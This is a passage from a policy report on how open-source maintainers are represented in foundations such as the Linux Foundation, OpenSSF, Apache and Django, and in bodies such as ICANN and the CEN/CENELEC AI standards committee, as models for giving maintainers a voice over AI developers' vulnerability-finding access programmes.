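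In January 2016 an individual member of the Linux Foundation asked The Register (2016) why his recurring payment had stopped. The site found that the foundation had amended its bylaws, now dated 15 January, and replaced the old scheme with one for "Individual Supporters", who got an email address and discounts but no vote. The foundation did not answer the site's questions. Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* noted that the foundation had not officially announced the change.

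Garrett compared the old and new bylaws and found changes in only two sections, as LWN's *Garrett* reported. Affiliates could no longer help elect directors, and the board no longer had to appoint at-large directors, though it still could. Garrett also pointed out that the changes came shortly after Karen Sandler announced she planned to stand for election. Sandler ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity funding a lawsuit over VMware's use of Linux code. The timing made people suspicious but doesn't prove a motive.

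Zemlin, who already led the foundation, replied in a Linux Foundation statement that the structure of the board had not changed. He said the same people remained as directors, the ratio of corporate to community members was the same, and kernel developers would still appoint theirs. The board had kept Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee as at-large directors in recognition of their long service. Zemlin said the foundation had made the change to offer individual supporters better value and to recruit community directors the way other leading organisations did. He also condemned the personal and often sexist attacks on Sandler during the dispute.

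Zemlin was right that nobody had lost a seat, but from then on the other directors decided whether to reappoint the at-large directors. The foundation could have given supporters better value without taking away their vote. The old system represented maintainers poorly, since anyone could vote by paying $99 and maintainers who didn't pay had no vote, but it did give outsiders a way to put a critic on the board.

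### OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega

The Linux Foundation passed Anthropic's April donation on to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, which are both part of the foundation. Only Linux Foundation members can join OpenSSF, and they pay a second fee to do so. That fee is currently $250,000 a year for the Premier tier and $5,000 to $50,000 a year for the General tier.

The charter in OpenSSF's *Participation Agreement*, approved in May 2024, gives each Premier member a seat on the governing board. General members elect one representative for every ten of them, up to three. Nonprofits share one seat. Contributors to OpenSSF's own technical projects elect one director, the Security Community Individual Representative.

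OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 20 board members. Fifteen represent Premier members, including Apple, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, and three represent General members. Rebecca Rumbul of the Rust Foundation represents nonprofits. Contributors elected only one of the 20, Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University. OpenSSF counted only a little over 267 active contributors in 2025. Most maintainers who get security reports don't work on OpenSSF's tools, so they can't vote even for the contributors' seat.

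The chair of the Technical Advisory Council, which sets OpenSSF's technical direction, is also supposed to have a board seat. Zach Steindler, the chair in 2025, is not on the list of directors. The charter allows a group of related companies no more than two votes. Steindler works for GitHub, and GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, already had one director each, so he could not have voted. This may be why he is not listed. The rule stops one company from dominating the board, but here it would also have denied the technical contributors a vote.

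Contributors have much more power on the council itself, where they elect six of the nine members and the board appoints three. In 2025 the council awarded $663,248 to 14 technical projects, up from $100,000 for five the year before. OpenSSF says anyone may join the technical work without being a member or paying. A maintainer who has the time therefore has a real chance to influence a security tool or guide. The elected members still tend to have corporate employers, and those on OpenSSF's 2026 list include people from Intel and Microsoft.

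OpenSSF's governing board approves the budget and meets in private unless it decides otherwise, so a maintainer who dislikes a decision may be unable to find out who voted for it. The Linux Foundation sits above the board and must approve changes to the charter. An earlier version, *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), also gave the Linux Foundation final authority over how OpenSSF used its money.

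In November, OpenSSF (2026) described itself as a "trusted, neutral hub". It can fairly claim to be neutral among its corporate members, since none can outvote the others. But 18 of its 20 directors come from companies, which makes it harder to be neutral between companies that find flaws and maintainers who have to fix them.

Alpha-Omega spends over $7 million a year, and its backers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Citi. Of the seven people on its leadership team, two work for Microsoft, two for AWS and one for Google. The other two are Michael Winser, a co-founder who used to work for Google and Microsoft, and Mirko Swillus, who previously led a German public fund for open-source software. None of the seven works for Anthropic or OpenAI, and Alpha-Omega doesn't present any of them as a representative elected by maintainers.

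Alpha-Omega has at least explained how it chooses whom to help. It says its work with the most critical projects relied on expert opinion and data, including OpenSSF's Criticality Score and a Harvard study of widely used code. Outsiders can check some of this, although expert opinion leaves plenty of room for judgement.

Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF also manage $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026, three weeks before Glasswing. The money came from Anthropic, OpenAI and five other companies or subsidiaries, most of which also back Alpha-Omega. In the announcement, the foundation promised direct work with maintainers, and Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing. Maintainers may well get useful help this way. But if they think the money is going to the wrong projects, they can complain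 but can't replace the people who allocate it.

### Foundations that contributors control

Corporate control of open-source foundations isn't inevitable. In *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?*, Robertson (2026) found that only two of nine foundations give sponsors board seats by rule.

The Apache Software Foundation, which also shared in Anthropic's April donation, is a charity whose members are all individuals. Existing members elect new ones, usually people who have contributed for years, and the members elect a board of nine every year. Sponsors get publicity but no board seats. Many Apache members work for large technology companies, but they vote as individuals and keep their membership when they change jobs.

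Apache therefore answers to its contributors in a way that the Linux Foundation does not, but only to those whom earlier members have admitted as members. A maintainer of a small Apache project who isn't a member can't vote for the board, and neither can a maintainer whose project is hosted elsewhere.

Elections also work on a smaller scale. The Django Software Foundation supports a popular tool for building websites, and its individual members elect its directors. In the latest vote, 50.2 per cent of those members voted, according to the foundation's *2026 DSF Board Election Results*. That is a respectable turnout for volunteers, and it suggests that open-source contributors will vote if it is clear who can vote and they know the candidates.

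Commonhaus, a foundation that started in 2024 with a group of established projects, mostly for the Java language, has each project appoint a representative to take part in its governance. This would be useful if an AI developer asked whether projects could accept a 90-day deadline for repairs, because each representative could ask a known group of people and bring back an answer. The arrangement distorts representation by counting a project with one maintainer as much as one with a hundred, but equal weight seems about right when the question is whether a project agrees to a deadline.

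### Limits on a single employer

A company can gain influence over a project without a reserved seat by paying people to work on it, since those people can then win elections. Robertson (2026), in *Who holds open source leadership when companies pay for the code?*, checked ten projects for limits on one employer's share of leadership positions and found them in three: Node.js, the OpenJS Foundation and the web standards body W3C. WordPress, PHP and Drupal have no such limit.

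Robertson then counted who led the teams that build WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. Automattic, the company of WordPress's co-founder, says it sponsors 93 contributors on 22 teams. It held more team representative seats than any other employer every year from 2018 to 2026, but its share was only 13 to 26 per cent. No other employer had more than three seats in a year. Robertson disclosed that she has held one of these seats, with GoDaddy paying for her hours, and that she now works for another company in the WordPress business. She cautions that her seat counts are minimums.

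So one company can pay for much of the work without taking most of the elected roles, even where no rule limits how many it can hold. But team representatives don't control WordPress as a whole, so we can't infer much about Automattic's influence over top-level decisions from its modest share of these roles.

The Linux Foundation also limits each corporate group to two directors, with no more than one from the same membership class. OpenSSF has a similar limit of two votes. These rules protect companies from one another. Platinum members hold 20 of the Linux Foundation's 24 company seats, and 20 separate companies can fill those seats without breaking the cap. If a maintainer wants fewer bug reports and some directors want more, it doesn't help the maintainer that those directors work for different firms.

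### Maintainers outside every foundation

Better elections would help only maintainers who belong to a foundation, and most don't. OpenSSF's tool for rating the importance of projects calculates scores for 500,000 of them every month. Even if all foundations together hosted 5,000 projects, which is probably generous, that would be 1 per cent of the number scored.

The people outside often work alone. In August 2025 Josh Bressers of the security firm Anchore found that some 7 million of the roughly 11.8 million open-source projects in a database had a single maintainer. Many of those are probably toys or abandoned experiments, but nearly half of the roughly 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code, also had a single maintainer.

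Most open-source maintainers are unpaid. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of businesses, surveyed more than 400 of them in 2024, and 60 per cent described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. The true share could be higher, because maintainers with no spare time are less likely to answer a survey.

Someone who maintains a library alone, unpaid and in their spare time, has little reason to join a foundation. Hosting brings legal help and shared services, but it may also mean transferring a trademark, adopting governance rules and attending meetings. Foundations therefore hear most from projects that are already organised, even though a flaw in a lone maintainer's package can do just as much damage.

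### The Cyber Resilience Act

The best evidence that foundations can serve these people anyway comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. The act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products with digital elements. They must assess risks, repair flaws during a support period and quickly report any that attackers are exploiting. The draft exempted open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, but did not make clear what counted as commercial. A volunteer who accepted donations or charged for support might have had to meet the same requirements as a large company.

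In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and other organisations complained in an open letter that lawmakers had heard too little from the open-source community. The letter asked the EU to recognise how open-source development differs from selling a product, consult the community and set up a lasting dialogue with it. The Python Software Foundation separately asked lawmakers to put responsibility on companies that sell to consumers and to exempt public collections of code. None of these bodies had a mandate from all maintainers.

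The final law, adopted in October 2024, met many of their demands. It also created a category called the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, in some cases, report flaws and incidents, but they don't face fines.

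| What the foundations wanted | What the law provides | What a maintainer outside any foundation gains |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for non-commercial work | Open-source software that its maker does not monetise falls outside the law, as do people who only contribute code to others' projects | Direct protection |
| Protection for public collections of code | Hosting software in an open repository does not in itself count as putting it on the market | Repositories can go on distributing free code |
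| Rules suited to nonprofit foundations | The lighter regime for stewards | Nothing directly, because only an organisation can be a steward |

Unaffiliated volunteers therefore gained a good deal from a campaign they had not authorised. The law also requires manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component to tell whoever maintains it, and to share the fix if they have written one. Maintainers will probably get more reports, but more of those reports should include a patch. OpenSSF produced a free course on the law, which had over 5,700 enrolments and which maintainers can take without joining OpenSSF.

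It is hard to say how much of this the foundations achieved, because companies and member states also wanted changes, and lawmakers had their own reasons not to frighten volunteers away from software that European industry depends on. But the final text matches the foundations' specific complaints closely enough that their campaign very likely made a difference.

The foundations did less for maintainers who earn money from their code. A freelancer who sells support for her own library at a profit may count as a manufacturer, with duties that apply in full from December 2027 and fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law makes some allowances for very small businesses, but it does not exempt them from all fines, as it does stewards. A foundation with staff lawyers is therefore treated more leniently than a freelancer working alone. There is a reason for the difference,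 since the freelancer profits from her product, but the foundations were better placed to explain their own difficulties to lawmakers than hers.

The volunteers who develop Debian, a Linux distribution, did try to speak with a mandate. They decide policy by vote, and in December 2023 they voted to issue a statement on the dangers the law posed to free software. Negotiators for the Parliament and member states had already reached a political agreement on 30 November. Debian could prove that its members supported the statement, but the foundations' letter had arrived more than seven months earlier, when the text was easier to change.

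The campaign worked under conditions that don't exist in negotiations over restricted AI models. The foundations argued in public, so maintainers could read the letter and disagree with it. Elected lawmakers made the final decision. The compromise placed its main new duties on the foundations themselves, so they weren't giving away anything that belonged to volunteers. Foundations, their corporate members and unpaid maintainers also shared the central goal of keeping free code exempt from a manufacturer's obligations, which would benefit them all.

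Those interests diverge over access to a model that finds software flaws. A company that depends on a library wants to scan it as soon as possible, while the volunteer who maintains it may want the company to wait until someone can help with the repairs. To speak for the volunteer, the Linux Foundation would have to argue against some of the companies on its board, in discussions with AI developers that also fund its security work. It faced neither problem in Brussels, so its success there is weak evidence of what it would do for maintainers in a private meeting with Anthropic.

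## What a reserved seat achieved for internet users at ICANN

Maintainers hold very few seats in the foundations that deal with AI developers, and an obvious remedy is to reserve some for them. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has reserved places for internet users for most of its history. Internet users are even more numerous and harder to list than maintainers, and ICANN has tried both electing and appointing their representatives.

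### What ICANN does and who takes part

The domain name system turns memorable names, such as example.org, into the numbers that computers use to find one another. ICANN, a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the top of this system. It signs contracts with registries, which keep the master list of names under an ending such as .org, and accredits registrars, which sell those names to the public. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) forbid it to regulate website content. But people's money and rights are still affected by its decisions, such as how much a registry may charge and who may look up a website's owner.

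ICANN practises multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society, technical experts and governments make the rules together. Three supporting organisations develop policy, one each for network addresses, country endings such as .de and generic endings such as .org. Governments, security specialists, the operators of the domain name system's central servers and individual users each have an advisory committee.

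The users' committee, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), speaks for anyone who goes online, whether or not they own a domain name. Charities, academics and campaigners can instead join the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group, which is part of the organisation for generic domain endings. That group has six votes on the council that manages policy for those endings, as many as the commercial users' group. ALAC may send only a non-voting liaison to the council.

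The two bodies can disagree about what users need. After the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, the non-commercial group pressed to keep website owners' details private, while ALAC put more weight on helping investigators trace fraudsters, and both could fairly say they were defending users.

### The worldwide election of 2000

The original plan was much more generous to users. It would have given them nine of the 18 board seats other than the president's, according to the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* by the Carter Center, a US nonprofit that monitors elections. In October 2000 ICANN filled five of the nine through a worldwide online vote in which each region elected one director.

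Anyone with an email and postal address could join for free. ICANN had hoped for 5,000 to 10,000 members and received more than 158,000 applications. Its servers were overloaded, and an unknown number of people never managed to register. Applicants then had to enter online a code sent by post, and about half did. The figures below are from ICANN (2000).

| Region | Members able to vote | Votes cast | Turnout |
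|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.5% |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% |
| Total | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% |

Turnout was high for a private organisation, since the company that ran the vote usually saw 13 to 18 per cent. But 130 voters in Africa chose as many directors as 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific, so an African vote carried more than 130 times the weight. According to the Carter Center, the committee that designed the election assumed that a later worldwide ballot for the other four seats could partly offset this imbalance, but ICANN never held one.

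Japanese companies helped to mobilise voters. *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, an international group of researchers and campaigners, reports that Japanese industry and government feared losing the only Japanese director. Companies in an ad hoc forum emailed their employees to encourage them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. The region elected Masanobu Katoh, a Fujitsu executive. The study adds that Japanese employers and unions had openly given such instructions in ordinary elections until the mid-1980s, and that people did not generally consider the practice unfair.

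Before the vote, some people worried that an organised interest might win all five seats. The regional system confined the Japanese campaign to one seat, but it also created the extreme differences in voting weight.

Many codes also reached African voters late or not at all, ICANN never translated the rules into Portuguese, and people with email but no web access could not vote. The study still called the election a success in Africa because it showed that users there wanted to choose directors themselves. The Carter Center considered the vote largely open and competitive, but found it virtually impossible to check the voters' list. It recommended treating the election as an experiment.

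The winners had real power. Karl Auerbach, the North American director and a critic of ICANN's management, wanted to inspect its corporate records without accepting management's conditions. He sued in 2002 and won, because California law gives directors, but not advisers, a right to see the records.

### How ICANN replaced the vote

In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, proposed ending the elections and giving the users' seats on the board to governments. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002) he complained that the organisation's structure was incomplete and its funding inadequate. Lynn wanted ICANN to keep to a narrow technical mission and said it had "no mandate to innovate new institutions of global democracy", according to IT World Canada's *Major overhaul of ICANN needed, says president*.

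User activists were outraged. One recalled in CircleID's *The At-Large* that they had already heard reports of ICANN's chief lawyer privately sounding out European officials. A board committee rejected the seats for governments in May, according to Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal*, but did not restore the vote. The board adopted the reform in June, and a nominating committee now chooses half the directors.

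Lynn had a point about the size of the electorate. The world had about 500 million internet users in 2002, and roughly one in 15,000 had voted. But the new system gave internet users no vote for directors.

ALAC replaced the elections. It has 15 members: two from each of five regional organisations and five chosen by the nominating committee. The regional organisations consist mainly of local user groups. In 2000 a user in Ghana could have voted from home for an ICANN director. Now the same user can join a local group that belongs to the African organisation, which picks two of ALAC's members.

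At first ALAC could send only a non-voting liaison to the board. In 2009 a working group reviewing At-Large, ICANN's whole structure for individual users, recommended two voting directors. The board agreed to one, and Sébastien Bachollet took the seat in December 2010.

### Advice, a director and a share in a veto

ALAC can advise the board on anything that affects individual users. The board has to reply in good time and explain what it did and why, but it can reject the advice by an ordinary majority. Consensus advice from the governments' committee is harder to reject. The board needs 60 per cent of its members, or ten of the 16 directors, to do so, and must then look for a compromise.

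The At-Large community also nominates one of the 16 directors. That director is not supposed to take instructions from users, because ICANN's bylaws require directors to act as individuals in ICANN's best interests, not as representatives of whoever nominated them. ALAC has some further influence over the board because it appoints five of the 15 voting members of the nominating committee, which chooses eight directors.

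The third power dates from 2016, when the US government gave up its contract with ICANN and outsiders needed some other way to control the board. ICANN created the Empowered Community, an association of five participants: the three supporting organisations, the governments' committee and ALAC. Together they can remove directors, reject budgets and ordinary bylaw changes, and enforce these rights in court. They must also approve any change to the most important bylaws, the Fundamental Bylaws. Users have one of the five places in the Empowered Community, compared with one of the 16 directors on the board.

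### Rejecting a budget, step by step

In May 2026 the Address Supporting Organization, or ASO (2026), told its members that ICANN's budget for the next financial year was open to rejection. Suppose ALAC wanted to reject it because it cut the travel money for user representatives. The procedure has four stages:

1. **Petition, 21 days.** An individual may petition one of the five participants, under that participant's own rules. ALAC would have to accept the petition and notify the others within this period. The complaint must concern a significant issue that somebody had already raised in the public consultation on the budget.
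2. **Support, 7 days.** At least one other participant must back the petition, or the process ends.
3. **Public forum, up to 21 days.** The participants and other interested people discuss the complaint with ICANN's directors and staff.
4. **Decision, up to 21 days.** Each participant supports the rejection, objects to it or abstains. Silence counts as abstention.

Rejection requires at least four supporters and no more than one objection. If ALAC supports a petition, it needs three of the other four to join it, so any two of them can defeat the petition by staying silent.

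If each of the other four had an even chance of supporting ALAC, independently of the rest, ALAC would win the support of at least three of them about 31 per cent of the time. If each had a 30 per cent chance, that would fall to about 8 per cent. ALAC also can't protect a budget it likes, because the other four can reject it over ALAC's objection.

The full procedure takes up to 70 days. If it had started on 11 May 2026, when the board gave notice of a bylaw amendment it had approved with the budget, it could have run until 20 July. ICANN's financial year starts on 1 July, so a temporary "caretaker" budget would have covered the gap. If the budget is rejected, the board must consider the participants' reasons, but it still writes the new budget itself.

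The rules are so complicated that one of ICANN's own guides misstates them. *Rejection Actions*, a short guide for managers of country-code domains, says that a rejection needs at least three supporters. Three is usually enough to reject an ordinary bylaw change, but rejecting a budget takes four.

### The petitions of 2025 and 2026

ALAC has recently tried to use these powers twice, both times over delayed reviews. The bylaws require regular reviews of ICANN's accountability, security and directory of domain owners, but ICANN had been postponing all three. In June 2025 ALAC asked the other participants to join it in demanding that the board reconsider the delay to the accountability review, but none did.

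ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) says that the others dismissed its request without explanation, but BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* reports that the organisation for country-code domains published its reasons. That organisation shared the concern about delays but wanted to pause and rethink the reviews before starting another one.

On 3 May 2026 the board approved a bylaw amendment that formally allowed the reviews to be paused. ALAC objected that the next accountability report might not appear until September 2029, nine years after the last one. It also accused ICANN of concentrating on new domain endings, which bring in money, at the expense of scrutiny. ALAC's chair signed the petition on 1 June, the last day allowed, which left a week to find one supporter.

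ASO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) reports that the address organisation asked for opinions on the mailing lists of the five regional registries that hand out network addresses, received no messages supporting the petition, and declined to back it. The council for country endings also declined, after a special meeting and comments from its community. Neither the organisation for generic endings nor the governments' committee offered support in time. On 9 June the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) confirmed that the petition had failed.

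The lack of messages is weak evidence of what network operators thought, because they had only a few days to study a dispute about review schedules. Most of them might have sided with the board. But the petition failed before it reached the public forum, so the board never had to defend the pause in front of all five participants.

BTW Media considers the high thresholds a reasonable defence against capture, since a single organised interest would have to win over several very different bodies. It also points out that the thresholds favour whatever the board has already decided. The Empowered Community works better when its members agree, as in July 2026, when four of the five approved changes to the Fundamental Bylaws and the fifth, the governments' committee, abstained. ALAC was free to start a challenge in both years, but it needed an ally to get even a public hearing.

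### Price caps and the sale of .org

Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit owned by the nonprofit Internet Society, runs .org, which many charities use. Until 2019 the registry's contract with ICANN capped its price increases at 10 per cent a year. When the contract came up for renewal, ICANN proposed removing the cap, which would bring the contract closer to the standard one for newer domain endings.

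More than 3,200 people and organisations commented, and nearly all opposed the change. No rule obliged ICANN to follow the comments, and it signed the new contract on 30 June 2019. It argued that domain owners would get notice of a price increase and could renew for up to ten years at the old price. Many comments followed a template from a trade association of domain investors, and ICANN's ombudsman compared some of them to spam. Using a template doesn't show that the senders were insincere, but it made their number easier to dismiss.

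The registrar Namecheap challenged the decision through ICANN's independent review process. In December 2022 a panel found that ICANN had broken its own rules on transparency when it removed the caps. The finding came more than three years after the contract and did not bring the caps back.

In November 2019, less than five months after the contract was signed, the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and digital-rights groups campaigned against the sale, collecting signatures from organisations around the world and demonstrating outside ICANN's headquarters. Members of the US Congress also wrote to ICANN. The contract gave ICANN the right to refuse a change in control of the registry.

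On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to reject the sale and warned that his office might act if it went ahead. The board postponed its decision, then refused consent on 30 April. Its reasons included the registry's change from a nonprofit to a business that would answer to investors, and the $360 million of debt it would take on.

Opponents were numerous both times, so numbers alone can't explain the different outcomes. Several things had changed:

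- The attorney general supervises nonprofits in California and can take them to court. Nobody with comparable power had intervened over the price caps.
- Refusing the sale required only a "no" from the board, while keeping the caps would have meant insisting on them in a contract negotiation that staff were conducting.
- The sale had a named buyer and a large price, which made it easier to explain and to campaign against.
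- The review of the sale lasted for months, which gave opponents time to organise and find allies.

The board was examining the sale closely before Becerra's letter and might have refused it anyway. But it had approved removing the price caps when no regulator was threatening it, so outside legal pressure probably mattered a good deal.

The users' reserved seat appears to have mattered much less. ALAC's advice on the sale mainly concerned safeguards for the contract if the deal went ahead, and the director from At-Large had one of 16 votes. In both disputes the owners of .org names had the most at stake, while ALAC exists to speak for the much larger group who only visit those sites and to whom an extra dollar a year for a domain name makes little difference.

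### Reviews of At-Large and research on legitimacy

Outside consultants have reviewed At-Large twice. Westlake Consulting supported keeping ALAC in 2008. ITEMS International was more critical in 2017, finding that a small group of experienced volunteers kept returning to the leading positions and that the structure was too complicated to attract many ordinary users. ITEMS proposed letting individuals join the regional organisations and work on policy without going through a local group. ALAC accepted some of the criticism but rejected the proposed model.

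Experienced volunteers are useful because ICANN's contracts and procedures take years to learn. But if the same people always attend, they may come to know one another's concerns better than those of the users they speak for. An election with few voters can have the same problem, but at least it lets an outsider stand against the incumbents.

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), by the political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte, draws on survey interviews with 467 people who took part in ICANN's work, including directors, staff and members of its various groups. On average, these participants had fairly high confidence in ICANN, and those closest to its centre tended to have more.

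Jongen and Scholte examined whether perceived inequality reduced confidence in ICANN in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (2022). Many participants thought influence at ICANN depended on factors such as language, gender and where people came from, and many saw this as a problem. But those who saw more inequality did not generally have much less confidence in ICANN.

So an institution can apparently keep its participants' trust even when they notice that some have more influence than others. The interviews don't show whether ordinary users trust ICANN, since most have never heard of it and people who had given up on it were unlikely to be in the sample. A survey of the maintainers inside an AI developer's access programme would have the same weakness.

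### Influence that leaves no trace

Defenders of ALAC reply that votes and failed petitions are a poor measure of its influence. Its members join the working groups that write policy and can object to a bad idea while it is still in the first draft. If they succeed, there is no later dispute to study. The board may also change a proposal because it expects ALAC to complain.

There was some evidence of early influence in 2026. After the public consultation on pausing the reviews, ICANN promised in its *Summary Report* (2026) to report regularly during the pause, simplify the basis for extending it, and schedule the restarted reviews so that they would not overlap. ALAC had commented in the consultation, but it complained afterwards that few, if any, of its recommendations appeared in the final text. ICANN may have accepted the easier requests and refused the ones ALAC cared about most, which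 would explain both the promises and the complaint.

ALAC also did not use its power to give formal advice, which the bylaws require the board to answer individually. It acknowledged in the petition that it had sent its views as an ordinary public comment instead.

Researchers could test the defenders' argument by comparing early drafts, ALAC's requests and final policies over several years, and checking whether other groups had asked for the same changes. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to believe that ALAC improves many details, but there is little reason to think it can stop something the board and the other groups want.

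### What would work for access to AI models

Maintainers would be easier to register than internet users were in 2000. Code-hosting sites and package libraries already record which accounts may publish a project, so an election could use those accounts instead of codes sent by post. The organisers would still have to decide how to weight large and small projects. A secret ballot would make it harder for employers to enforce voting instructions, but it would not stop them from recruiting voters.

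Anthropic or OpenAI could easily copy the duty to answer advice by promising a written reply within two weeks whenever a recognised maintainers' body gave formal advice on the criteria for access. Maintainers would also need money for their representatives' time. ICANN pays for ALAC's staff support and much of its travel, mostly from fees on domain names, and few volunteers could serve for long without similar help.

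A place in a coalition would be less useful if maintainers needed the support of AI developers, security vendors and large customers to get a hearing. ALAC had this problem in 2025 and 2026. BTW Media suggests ICANN could hold a public hearing, with no power to decide, before other participants have to choose sides. Maintainers could have a similar right to call a hearing on their own when a developer changes its access rules. The developer would have to explain itself in public, though maintainers could not veto the change.

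Other features of ICANN would be hard to reproduce. Its bylaws give the Empowered Community rights that it can enforce in court, while AI developers have given no such rights to the people their access decisions affect. An advisory seat at Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore be weaker than ALAC's position unless a contract or law protected it. ICANN also coordinates a single worldwide system, whereas a maintainers' representative at one AI developer would have no say over its competitors, or over a US government order like the one that switched off two of Anthropic's models in June.

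Slowness is another obstacle. Open models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by six to seven months, and a 70-day procedure would use up about a third of that time while those excluded waited. Hearings and vetoes of this kind suit lasting rules, such as who qualifies for access and how to appeal, much better than individual applications.

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study argued that ICANN, though legally a private corporation, needed a public voice to the extent that its work resembled a government's. AI developers resemble a government less than ICANN did, because they built their models themselves and did not take over a public function. But if their choices determine which hospitals and banks can find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, the same reasoning gives outsiders some claim to a voice. The sale of .org suggests that this voice would count for more if a public authority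 could also step in.

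## What open participation achieved in standards bodies

ICANN reserved places for internet users. Most standards bodies instead let anyone with an interest join, in the hope that a wide mix of participants will produce a balanced result. The committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act is a good test of that hope, because it attracted unusually many people from outside industry and a campaign group has tried to count who took part.

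### From a request to a vote

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. It requires them to manage risks and use suitable data, but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how much bias is too much. Harmonised standards supply these details. A European standards organisation writes them at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its product complies with the law. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but following the standard is easiest, so its wording matters a lot.

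The European Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. The steps below mostly follow the account that the Commission gave in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The costs come largely from *Bias baked in* by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group interviewed more than ten people active in AI standards for it.

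| Step | Who acts | What it takes to have influence |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after consulting stakeholder organisations that the EU funds | Staff who follow policy in Brussels |
| National position | A "mirror committee" in each country's standards body | A membership fee, usually, and time for meetings in each country |
| Drafting | Working groups of experts | Years of meetings, with travel and hotels typically at the expert's own cost |
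| Public enquiry | Anyone may comment on the finished draft, through the national bodies | Time to read a technical text and propose exact changes |
| Formal vote | The national bodies | Support in enough mirror committees |
| Publication | The Commission, which checks the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | No role for participants, though member states and the European Parliament can object later |

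According to the Commission, a European standard takes six years on average. If a small firm sends an engineer for two days a month throughout, it gives up 144 working days, or about two-thirds of a working year, not counting travel. A multinational can spread that work across a standards department. Newcomers also have to learn the procedure. One participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents.

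The public enquiry is by far the cheapest step to take part in, but it comes after the experts have settled most of the text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it and set the starting point for everyone else.

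### Counting the participants

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts. To identify them, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added some whom others had described as members, and checked conference profiles. It found 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
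| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that it could not confirm every membership, but saw no reason to suspect a bias in who reported it. One fairly obvious source of bias is that consultants find clients on LinkedIn, so they have much more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

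The sample is also incomplete. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57, and companies and consultancies could account for anywhere from 39 per cent of the experts (if none of the 57 belonged to either) to 68 per cent (if all did). The sample alone is not enough to establish that industry had a majority.

The Commission has given differing accounts of who participates. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, and the results were available only on CEN and CENELEC's internal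 platform. The Commission did not say how many replies there were or how the questionnaire classified consultants.

How consultants are classified could explain the whole disagreement. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had ticked "independent", 62 per cent of that sample would fall outside industry. But consultants don't have to say publicly who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, and outsiders can't tell whose interests they represent.

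A headcount also counts someone who attends twice a year the same as someone who writes the text. An officer active in one national AI committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards, though such committees may have dozens of members or more than a hundred.

### One employer in several delegations

A company with branches in several EU countries can join each country's standards body, take part in its mirror committee and have employees sent to JTC 21 from different countries. In meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. One experienced expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who all had the same line manager and made very similar points, which looked like consensus.

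The group identified four current Microsoft employees on the committee, four from IBM, four from Huawei and two from Amazon, but only one person from most European companies. In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and a convenor has to judge whether they broadly agree, so seven people with one employer can make a minority view look like a European one.

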